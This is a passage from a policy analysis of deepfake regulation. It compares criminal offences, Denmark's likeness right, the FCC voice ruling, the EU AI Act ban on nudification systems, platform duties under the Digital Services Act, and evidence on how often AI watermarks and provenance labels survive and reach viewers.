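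American law also limits what a ban can cover when no real person appears in the image. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

### Making, imitating and calling

In England and Wales, it has been an offence since January 2024 to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the image only appears to show them. The basic offence requires no intention to cause harm. Prosecutors must show that the victim did not consent and that the accused did not reasonably believe otherwise. Someone who shares such an image to cause distress or for sexual gratification faces up to two years in prison.

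Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody shares it. Ball advises against this step because he thinks a crime of making deepfakes could easily become too broad. The British offence limits that risk by covering only intimate images. Parliament had already acted on images of children in 1994, when it extended the law on indecent photographs to "pseudo-photographs". If the classmate is under 18, the student in Britain could therefore be prosecuted under that law for making the picture.

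The British government has also moved against tools, announcing in December 2025 an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools. In early 2026 it decided to introduce the offence through the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament. The bill already contained an offence for AI tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum of five years in prison. The government described the nudification offence as aimed at tools designed for that purpose, a description that fits an app advertised for undressing people much better than a general chatbot that will do so when asked.

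In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their body, face and voice. They could demand that platforms remove imitations shared without their consent, and could seek compensation. The proposal exempted parody and satire, and the protection would last for fifty years after death. Ball, who also wants to protect everyone's likeness, would end that protection five years after death. The government aimed to have the law in force by the end of March 2026, though parliament could change the details.

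The Danish design is the broadest of these in subject matter, because it doesn't depend on sex, fraud or an intention to deceive. It would cover the classmate's picture and the cloned voice of the retired father's daughter. It might also cover the comedian's video of the singing minister, depending on whether a court accepted it as satire. The person whose likeness was copied would have to bring the claim, and the remedies would mostly be removal and compensation. The daughter would gain little from this right against a caller she cannot identify.

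The United States regulates AI voices in telephone calls as a means of communication, under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally forbids calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The following month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. The ruling took effect immediately and needed no new legislation, which makes it a good example for those who argue that existing law can cover new tools.

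The rule requires consent, so a call with an AI voice violates it if the person never agreed to the call, even if they are told the voice is AI. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, without proving that they lost money. The statute appears to cover the call to the retired father, but it is mainly useful against companies and campaigns that make thousands of calls and can be traced.

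The ruling has carried less authority since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the statute. A judge could now decide that an AI voice is not "artificial" in the sense Congress intended, although the word's plain meaning makes that unlikely. The FCC fined the New Hampshire consultant $6 million under a separate, older rule against falsifying caller ID.

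### The EU's ban on systems

The EU's ban goes furthest in regulating how companies build their products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two practices to the list of prohibited AI practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover that particular generation or manipulation. Posting a holiday photograph is therefore not consent to a nude version of it, nor does a performer's consent to one scene extend to another. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material,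 with narrow exceptions such as police work and testing a system's safeguards.

The ban does not apply to every system that could produce such material. A provider breaks it in either of two situations, set out in Article 5(1a):

- The prohibited output is the intended purpose of the system.
- The prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

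The first test covers apps sold for digitally undressing people. A company may still offer a system for making sexual images of real people, but only if it distributes the system in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate those people's consent. The second test covers general image generators and chatbots. Regulators ask what users can foreseeably make the system do and what the provider has done to prevent that. This avoids the problem that Ball found in Tennessee's law, because regulators need not decide a chatbot's primary purpose.

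Under the regulation, safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable tricks. They need not be perfect, which matters because OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, and Köver notes that users can get around those blocks.

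Open-weight models are the hardest case. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others, because that would stifle research and favour the largest companies. Under the regulation, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. Köver explains that if someone removes an open model's safeguards, the modified version counts as a new system and that person is responsible for it.

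Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. An advertising agency that gets a nude image by accident does not break it, and may keep using a badly protected image generator for lawful work. The ban does not cover the student, who is a private person, but it does cover the company behind the app. The regulation also allows criminal prosecution under other laws. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish manipulated sexual images of a person without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

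The ban excludes cartoonish pictures and realistic ones that leave the intimate parts covered. A realistic image of an adult in a bikini, made without her consent, would therefore generally fall outside Article 5(1)(ba). Yet such images were part of the Grok episode, which did most to draw attention to the problem and which Masnick describes as putting people, including children, in bathing suits. Legislators accepted that gap partly to protect lawful uses such as apps for trying on clothes.

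Violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the labelling rules. Jarovsky points out that the cap for small and medium-sized companies is again the lower of the two figures. An independent nudification app with a turnover of 1 million euros would therefore face a fine of at most 70,000 euros. Being ordered off the market or removed from an app store is probably a greater threat to such an app.

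National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the meaning of "reasonable and adequate" is not yet settled.

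The table arranges the measures roughly from those that judge a person's act to those that judge how someone built a system.

| Measure | What it targets | Who must comply | Is a harmful purpose needed? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act offences | Publishing intimate images, or threatening to | Anyone | For adults, intent to harm or actual harm; for minors, an abusive or sexual purpose | In force since May 2025 |
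| England and Wales, intimate image offences | Sharing, making or requesting images | Anyone | Not for the basic offences | Sharing since January 2024, making since February 2026 |
| Denmark, likeness right | Sharing realistic imitations | Anyone, and platforms on request | No | Proposed June 2025 |
| US, FCC ruling | Calling with an AI voice without consent | Callers | No | In force since February 2024 |
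| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act takedown duty | Leaving a reported image up after 48 hours | Platforms | No | In force since May 2026 |
| UK, nudification tool offence | Creating or supplying the tool | Toolmakers and suppliers | The tool must be designed for it | Announced December 2025 |
| EU, Article 5, first test | Supplying a system intended for the purpose | Providers | The system must be intended for it | In force since December 2026 |
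| EU, Article 5, second test | Supplying a system without adequate safeguards | Providers | No | In force since December 2026 |

American supporters of bans like conduct rules because a court judges a wrongful act and leaves the technology alone. This applies to the offences at the top of the table, but much less to the EU's second test. Like the marking duty in Article 50(2), that test requires providers to build something into their systems and measures the result against the state of the art. But it can protect people before anyone has made a picture of them. It also requires different evidence. To charge the student, a prosecutor needs the picture and evidence of who sent it, whereas an inspector examining a chatbot needs a set of test prompts and a view on how many failures are too many. The regulation gives no number.

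## The case for using both and adding duties for tool makers and platforms

The third position is that labels and bans address different problems, and that neither works without duties on the companies between the person who makes a fake and the people who see it. Someone who makes a fake may be unwilling to label it, and the authorities may be unable to reach someone who breaks a ban. The operators of nudification apps are often anonymous or abroad, so they tend to escape both rules. But these operators depend on search engines, app stores, payment firms and web hosts, which are easier to find and have more to lose.

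Most advocates of these duties work on sexual deepfakes, where labels help least, and they focus on bans and intermediaries. The case for also keeping labels rests on content like the comedian's video, which few people would want to ban. The EU already has all three elements. Article 50 of the AI Act requires labelling, Article 5 bans certain systems, and the Digital Services Act covers platforms.

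### Liability along the supply chain

The campaign group Control AI made an early version of the argument in *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), which describes a supply chain from a few companies to billions of potential users. Model developers train the systems, model providers offer them to the public, and compute providers rent out the processing power. Miotti and Wasil would make it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, and would hold all three kinds of company liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable steps against them.

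Developers would have to show that users cannot easily get around their safeguards and that their training data contains no illegal material. Model and compute providers would have to monitor customers and cut off those who try to make deepfakes, much as banks must watch for money laundering. Miotti and Wasil also cite GPS chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons.

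The proposal has two drawbacks that later versions try to avoid. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated media, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Taken literally, that definition covers the comedian's video of the finance minister. One of its suggested safeguards is to offer models only through an interface that the provider can close, which would rule out open-weight release. AlgorithmWatch, in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, also wants AI companies, platforms and perpetrators held accountable, but the group has also warned against making open-model developers answer for every misuse.

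In *Targeted and Ignored*, a study from the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material. Of those, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

Only eight of the 50 politicians appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two were the subject of "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait. A gateway page need not contain any AI-generated content, so there may be nothing to label and no unlawful image to take down. Shultz and colleagues argue that the pages break EU data protection law, but enforcement depends largely on a victim noticing the page and complaining. They want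 the ban on nudification apps to cover gateway sites too.

### What the largest platforms must do

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks arising from their design and use, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, damage to elections and gender-based violence.

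Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has found. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the list of options, which includes changing recommendation algorithms or advertising systems, removing illegal content faster, and marking deceptive fakes prominently. A platform can therefore label a misleading political video and remove a forged nude under the same article. Platforms must have their compliance audited independently and publish the results.

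This design's weakness is that it doesn't require any particular result. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, reported in July that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some of the largest services. It described how platforms respond, but declined for the second year running to call any of those practices good or best. Elections are better covered because the European Commission (2024) has issued guidelines on the measures platforms should take against election risks.

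Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act can also strengthen a ban. Article 5 of the AI Act makes nudification apps unlawful but does not address the app stores that offer them. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to fill this gap by questioning the app stores, Google Search and Meta, including on whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence.

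None of this applies to smaller services. Shultz and colleagues point out that the sites they examined are small, often hosted or registered outside the EU, and subject only to the ordinary procedure for reporting illegal content.

### Search engines, app stores, payment firms and hosts

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, studied the same trade from the UK. It reported in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that a simple search returned links to nudification apps on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo. When asked for a list of such apps, all six chatbots tested refused. The UK's Online Safety Act has required search engines since 2025 to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, so the gap here is in enforcement.

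Shultz and colleagues propose a narrower duty for search engines, which would have to automatically drop every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. At present, victims have to request removal one web address at a time. Authorities seized CFAKE, a site that hosted deepfake pornography, in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for the names of ten members of the European Parliament.

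British law treats app stores as ancillary services and does not require them to carry out the risk assessments that search engines must. ISD wants ministers to use their existing powers to change this. Its searches suggest that stores can act without such a duty. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudification apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same search terms returned none. However, keyword searches miss photo editors and face-swapping apps that can do the same thing but are described differently.

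Enlisting payment firms is harder than it seems. ISD detected Square on 39 of the 181 nudification sites it identified, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It did not check whether those payment options worked, and found no evidence that the companies knew about them. When it examined 28 sites more closely, it found card payments that went through a familiar-looking checkout page but settled in cryptocurrency. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency, which users can buy through Apple or Google. One site recruited "dealers" to collect money through personal payment apps, where the transfers look like payments between individuals. A duty on card companies alone would push more of the trade into these channels, though a duty on Apple and Google could reach the sale of Stars.

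Hosting may be a better target, because ISD found that the sites rely on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a smaller number of connected operators often run them. Shultz and colleagues want due-diligence duties for hosts, domain registrars, payment providers and app stores, partly through the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act and partly through British-style "failure to prevent" liability.

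That model comes from the Bribery Act 2010. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe for its benefit, even if no manager knew, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A 2023 law extended the model to fraud, but only for large organisations. If the model also covered nudification tools, prosecutors would not have to prove that a host knew what its customer was selling, because the host would have to show that it had made proper checks.

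The analogy is imperfect because the British offences concern people who act on a company's behalf, such as employees and agents, whereas a nudification site is only a customer of its host. Holding a company responsible for its customers' crimes goes further, and the rules on money laundering are probably a closer precedent.

Advertising shows why supporters do not trust disclosure that nobody checks. The Digital Services Act requires advertisements on platforms to state who paid for them. Shultz, in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, describes thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudification apps in which those details were fictitious or impossible to verify. Advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan carried apparently genuine details, and most of the advertisers were in Southeast Asia. Shultz suggests that either Meta tolerated the false entries in Europe or the Asian rules are easier to enforce.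 He proposes allowing platforms to carry advertisements only from verified businesses based in the countries the advertisements target.

Some of the problem is beyond the reach of all these companies. ISD describes users, many of them on the message board 4chan, who download open image models, follow step-by-step guides and generate pictures on their own computers. They need no app store and pay nobody. The remaining intermediaries are the public marketplaces where people share models adapted to imitate a particular person. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 such models since late 2022.

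### Where labels and bans meet

In a combined system, a label should not excuse content that a ban forbids. The Commission already applies this rule when it advises platforms on assessing possible child abuse material. An American bill of 2023 described by Miotti and Wasil, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, took a different approach. It would have punished people for making malicious deepfakes, including sexual ones, without labelling them. Under that bill, the student could have avoided the penalty by captioning the classmate's picture.

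Marks can also help enforce a ban. Susser and colleagues note that a watermark may identify the specific system that generated an item, and California requires hidden disclosures to do so. This matters for the EU's ban on systems, because a regulator trying to show that a chatbot reproducibly makes forbidden images must link the images to it. A mark is much less likely to help against an app built for abuse, since watermarking depends on the provider's cooperation.

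A mark is also better as a lead than as proof. Susser and colleagues explain that developers design AI watermarks to be hard to remove, whereas traditional watermarks have to be hard to forge. If someone can copy a company's watermark onto an image from elsewhere, a court needs other evidence before it blames the company. The mark also may not identify the user, in which case the police would have to ask the provider for account records.

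A rule against removing marks is itself a use ban, because it forbids an act regardless of what the content shows. It is hard to enforce, as bans usually are, because someone who crops or converts a file at home is unlikely to be caught. Extending the rule to suppliers of removal tools, as China does, again shifts enforcement to a smaller number of companies.

### The three cases under each regime

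The table applies each approach to the comedian, the classmate and the father. The last column assumes labels, bans and duties on intermediaries together.

| Case | Labels only | Bans only | Both, with duties on intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comedian's video of the minister | Catches the deception, if viewers notice the label. Misses copies that fans repost without it. Burdens the comedian with a notice. | Catches little if satire is exempt. Misses viewers who are taken in. Burdens the comedian with the risk of prosecution. | Catches some reposted copies, if platforms read the hidden mark. Misses copies that have lost it. Burdens the comedian if a cautious platform removes the video. |
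| The nude picture of the classmate | Catches nothing that hurt her, though a mark may help prove the picture fake. Misses the student. Burdens every lawful image tool with marking. | Catches the student, the app if regulators can reach it, and copies she reports. Misses apps run anonymously from abroad. Burdens general image tools with safeguards. | Also catches the app's access to stores, search results and payments. Misses pictures made with a downloaded model. Burdens lawful adult businesses with checks or refusals. |
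| The call in the daughter's cloned voice | Catches almost nothing, since the father will not check for a mark. Misses the caller. Burdens honest users of synthetic voices. | Catches the caller if the police find him. Misses most of the chance to stop the payment. Burdens few lawful users. | Also catches some callers through the voice company's customer records. Misses voices cloned on a home computer. Burdens the company's other customers with identity checks. |

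The combination adds most in the classmate's case, where the app is a business with suppliers. In the father's case, almost all the gain comes from the duty on the voice-cloning company. If it had to verify its customers, as Miotti and Wasil propose, the police would have a name to start from, and some scammers would look for another tool. In the comedian's case, the added duties may do more harm than good. A label already addresses most of the concern about the video, and a new duty on platforms would give them a reason to take it down.

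### Cost and over-removal

The main objection to layered duties combines that risk with their expense. A company that runs both an image generator and a very large platform in the EU must mark its output, supply a detector, maintain safeguards against sexual images, assess systemic risks every year and pay for audits. Due diligence on customers would add to this work. Regulators also need staff. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises the AI Act there, has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks, Köver reports.

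Platforms have an incentive to remove too much, because they risk a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but usually lose nothing by deleting a lawful joke. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also protects them from liability for good-faith removals. A payment firm liable for its customers' conduct has a similar reason to drop every adult website, because inspecting them costs more than the firm earns from their fees.

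Supporters reply that duties can apply to systems rather than to individual posts. Enarsson, in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online*, argues that the EU avoids censoring content by relying on the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. Article 34 counts harm to freedom of expression as one of those risks, so a platform that deletes satire in bulk fails to meet the article's requirements. Users can also take disputes over removals to independent settlement bodies.

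The reply is convincing for a duty such as dropping a seized domain from search results, because an authority has already decided and the company only has to comply. It is less convincing for a 48-hour deadline, which leaves little time to weigh anyone's rights. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, law since April 2026, now also sets that deadline for reported intimate images.

The hardest question for supporters is how the duties should vary with a service's size. Limiting the heaviest duties to very large services spares small firms the cost, but Shultz and colleagues object to that limit because most of the sites they found are small. Extending full risk assessments to every small host would be expensive, and the hosts that serve abusers would be the least likely to comply. A duty to act once an authority has identified an illegal site would cost far less, but it would not help people whose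 pictures the site had already processed.

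## How often marks and labels reach the viewer

The combined approach depends on platforms reading hidden marks and turning them into visible labels. For the comedian's video of the singing minister to be labeled, the AI tool must add a mark, and the mark must survive whatever happens to the file before somebody posts it. The platform must then look for that kind of mark and put a label where viewers will notice it. Researchers and journalists have tested most of these steps and found that marks go missing at each step tested.

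### Marks made of word choices

Text is the hardest case because a watermark in plain text has to consist of the words themselves. A language model writes one token at a time, and often several words would serve equally well. In the simplest kind of text watermark, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to select part of the vocabulary as favoured words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. The favoured words change at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can work out which words were favoured at each step and count how many of them the text contains.

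A person writing without the key uses favoured words only by chance. If chance produces them a share p of the time, a text of T words should contain about pT of them. The detector compares this with g, the number it actually finds:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. A high z therefore means that chance is unlikely to explain the surplus.

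Suppose the software favours half the vocabulary at each step, and a 200-word passage contains 130 favoured words. An unmarked passage would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so 130 is about 4.2 standard deviations above average. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would contain that many.

Suppose someone rewrites half the words. The 100 unchanged words still include about 65 favoured ones, but the 100 new words include only about 50, because the editor does not have the key. The total falls to 115 and z to about 2.1. Roughly one unmarked passage in 60 would score at least that high, so a teacher could not fairly accuse a student on that evidence.

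Longer texts give stronger evidence. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the length.

| Words in the passage | z if nobody edits it | z if someone rewrites half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Rewriting half the words of a text halves z, and quadrupling the length doubles it, so a half-rewritten text has to be four times as long as an untouched one to give the same evidence.

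Real editing can do more damage than this, because each division of the vocabulary depends on the words before it, so changing one word can also spoil the count for the next few. Predictable writing also leaves less room for a mark. Susser and colleagues explain that images, audio and video are easier to watermark than text, and stories easier than computer code. If only 55% of the words in a dry factual passage were favoured, 200 words would give a z of just 1.4 before any editing.

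### The text watermarks now in use

A language model normally uses a random number to choose among several suitable words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that instead derives this number from a secret key and the few preceding words, without tilting the odds towards any group of words. Someone with the key can then check whether the words in a text match the choices the key would have produced. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which builds on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When Google DeepMind tried SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to its Gemini models, users' ratings showed no significant change.

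The limits that Anthropic admits largely match those expected from the arithmetic. Short texts give little evidence of a watermark. Factual statements, sums and code carry less of it, because there is often only one right answer. If a user asks only for corrections to grammar and punctuation, the watermark can be only in those corrections, which may be too few to detect it. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, and replacing every word removes it. Anthropic adds that it is then arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated.

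A positive result shows only that Claude probably had some part in the text, since the detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. A negative result shows even less, because the text may come from another company's model or from an older Claude model without the watermark. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists four older models that lack at least one kind of mark. It also warns that Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

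Most people cannot use Anthropic's text detector, which is available to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar organisations, and to companies that must check their own output. Someone who receives a suspicious letter can have it tested only through one of them.

Google's position is similar. In a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small game asked whether text that came through Gemini's programming interface was watermarked, because the AI Act requires a mark. A Google employee said it was not, then checked with colleagues and said it was. Google later confirmed in the thread that it has no public tool for checking such text. Its public detector covers images, video and audio. Google has also released code that lets companies watermark text from models they run themselves, but those companies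 hold their own keys, so Google's detector would not help with their text either.

OpenAI reportedly shelved a text watermark in 2024. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, the company is now adding an invisible watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and developers who use its programming interface can opt in. OpenAI found in its tests that editing can weaken the mark. Because of the geographical limit, text that someone generates in Chicago and posts in Berlin would apparently carry no watermark.

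The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) reviews five approaches, including alternatives to watermarking such as logging and detection without marks. With logging, a provider keeps a record of its output and later compares suspicious texts with it. This works even for code and short answers, where a watermark is weak, but the provider has to store what its system wrote for each user. Detectors that need no mark look for typical features of AI writing, without a key that specifies which pattern to expect.

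### Signed metadata and how files lose it

Image, audio and video files can also carry a C2PA record. The AI tool writes a statement about how it made the file, adds a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use software to verify the signature and recompute the code. The check fails if somebody has altered the file's contents or the statement. The record can contain much more detail than a watermark.

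The signature does not keep the record attached to the picture. The record is stored beside the image data in the file. A program that converts or compresses the picture writes a new file from the image data and leaves the record out unless it supports C2PA. The program would have to sign a new record that refers to the old one, rather than just copy the old one, because the code computed from the old file would not match the new file.

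A screenshot is a new image, so it carries none of the original file's metadata. Platforms routinely make smaller copies of uploads, and some deliberately remove metadata because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove or damage provenance metadata.

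A fan who screen-records the comedian's video to send to a friend unknowingly makes a copy without the provenance record. Susser and colleagues point out that an unsigned file would be suspicious only if people applied provenance tools to all content, including authentic photographs, and many different services preserved the records. Few photographs now online have such records.

Companies have responded with the layered marking that the EU code now calls for. OpenAI began putting Google's SynthID watermark into its images in May 2026 and into audio in July, alongside the C2PA record. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that if the watermark contains a unique identifier, software can potentially also use it to recover a lost record. That would work only if someone had kept a copy of the record elsewhere.

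### How well image watermarks last

Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). If 1% of those images and videos lost the watermark, more than a billion would be left without one.

Meta watermarks images with its own system, Content Seal. Reuters tested the company's detector on 40 pictures made with Meta's image generator, The Next Web reports in *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. The detector recognised all of them, but it missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to roughly a third or a half of their size.

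Crops of that size are common. Cropping a widescreen picture to a full-height vertical one for a phone keeps just under a third of it. Meta had said its detector could recognise cropped images, but it told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove the signal. A test of forty pictures from one new generator is weak evidence about other watermarks, but it did use the company's own images and detector, which should be the easiest combination.

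Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who had not evaluated Meta's tool, gives a general explanation in the university's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026). He says watermark detection is highly effective while the mark is intact, but cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken it. How much these changes weaken it depends on the watermark's design. Developers can make a mark stronger, but Susser and colleagues explain, for text especially, that a stronger signal can distort the output more.

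EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector for its SynthID watermark failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It adds that strong compression, heavy filters or substantial edits may also defeat the detector, and that internet users have built tools that purportedly remove the watermark.

Susser and colleagues cite Zhang and others, who proved in 2024 that, under assumptions they consider natural, any watermark can be deliberately removed without reducing the quality of the content. The proof does not mean that removal is always easy. The EU's marking rule asks for marks that resist deliberate attacks as far as this is technically feasible, so the proof suggests that regulators will be judging how much effort removal takes.

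### Tools that add no mark

Some AI-generated content is never marked. Software adds a text watermark as it picks each word from the model's list of candidates. Users have no access to this step when a company runs the model on its own computers, but someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machine can change or replace the software. The same applies to an image generator that adds its watermark after making the picture.

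An open-weight developer can still include watermarking code, and a business that wants to comply with the law has a reason to use it, but the people ISD described, who make sexual images on their own computers with downloaded models, do not. A developer could try to train the mark into the model so that users can't skip a separate watermarking step. However, people who can retrain the model may also be able to weaken the mark.

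Many commercial tools also lacked marks before the law required them. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in four (8%). Because the largest services produce far more images than the smallest, the proportion of AI images with a mark could have been much higher or lower than 38%.

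A more recent test of popular tools found more marking than the earlier study. In September 2026, as a step in a larger audit of social media platforms, researchers from Maastricht and St Gallen generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten widely used tools (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable mark. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. Ten leading tools are not a fair sample of the market, but the increase is in line with what supporters of the EU's marking rule predicted.

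A mark is of little use if nobody can read it, and companies were slower to provide public detectors. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, worked with WITNESS to look for such detectors from thirteen providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have none. Of the others, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. Indicator ran the tests just after California's law and the EU's rule took effect, and the EU gave existing systems until December to comply, so some of these gaps may since have closed.

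EBU Spotlight also reports that OpenAI's tool checked still images and audio but not video, so some journalists checked screenshots from a clip instead. Even after the EU code's signatories have made their detectors work together, a negative result will not rule out that the content came from an open-weight model.

### What platforms do with marked files

Viewers rarely use detectors, so in practice platforms decide whether marked content gets a label. Indicator tested how often they label it in the autumn of 2025 by publishing 516 posts of marked content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

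Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos it made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The result depended on the platform, the tool that made the file, and even the device Indicator used to upload it.

Much of the trouble came from incompatible metadata. IPTC compared where the generators wrote their marks with where the platforms looked for them. Meta's AI tool recorded an image's origin in an older, simpler metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA. Instagram seemed to read the older field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it could not interpret Google's version of C2PA, which was more complex than OpenAI's. A picture could therefore carry a correct, intact mark and still go unlabelled.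 This should be the easiest kind of failure to fix, since nobody is trying to hide anything and every company involved has promised to label AI content.

The most thorough evidence comes from the September 2026 audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 test files as ordinary public posts, except for the images on YouTube, which accepted only video in this test. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Seven of the 59 uploads were Luma files without a machine-readable mark, and excluding them raises the rate only to 65%.

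All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of the files from OpenAI, even though both carried valid C2PA records. X labelled nothing from Adobe, although Adobe is a leading supporter of the C2PA standard. X and TikTok each labelled everything from its own owner's tools.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts, where the platform allowed it, and examined the files again. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The marks that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect, which supports the case for a watermark as a second layer. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the files. On the other platforms, a person could download a labelled video and post it elsewhere with nothing in the metadata to alert the next service.

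These upload tests cover favourable conditions, in which an honest person posts an unaltered file directly from the generator. To study ordinary posts, the auditors searched the four platforms in late August 2026 using 20 keywords. Fifteen, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", concerned subjects on which EU law expects the largest platforms to manage systemic risks. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", concerned AI. After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, the auditors had 10,722 posts.

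Three of the researchers, all experienced with AI content, then examined 500 randomly selected posts, 125 from each platform. They applied the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on deepfakes and judged each post as a viewer with limited digital skills might, after one viewing at normal speed. At least two people coded each post. They agreed 74% to 98% of the time on the main questions and settled disagreements by discussion.

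The researchers classified 177 posts as fully or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these as deepfakes. Among the 400 posts from the searches on risky subjects, 43 (11%) were deepfakes. Fourteen of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label, counting any labels that uploaders had added with the platform's own tool. The deepfakes in the sample included invented war footage and many false depictions of politicians. Where view counts were visible, the median was 160,000.

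The 33% figure is rough because it is based on only 43 cases. Sampling error alone makes anything from about a fifth to nearly a half plausible, and the rates for single platforms, which ranged from 20% to 50%, are based on even fewer posts. The coders also counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. Five posts that the coders judged authentic or unclear carried a platform's AI label, which suggests that platforms can sometimes detect AI content that careful viewers miss.

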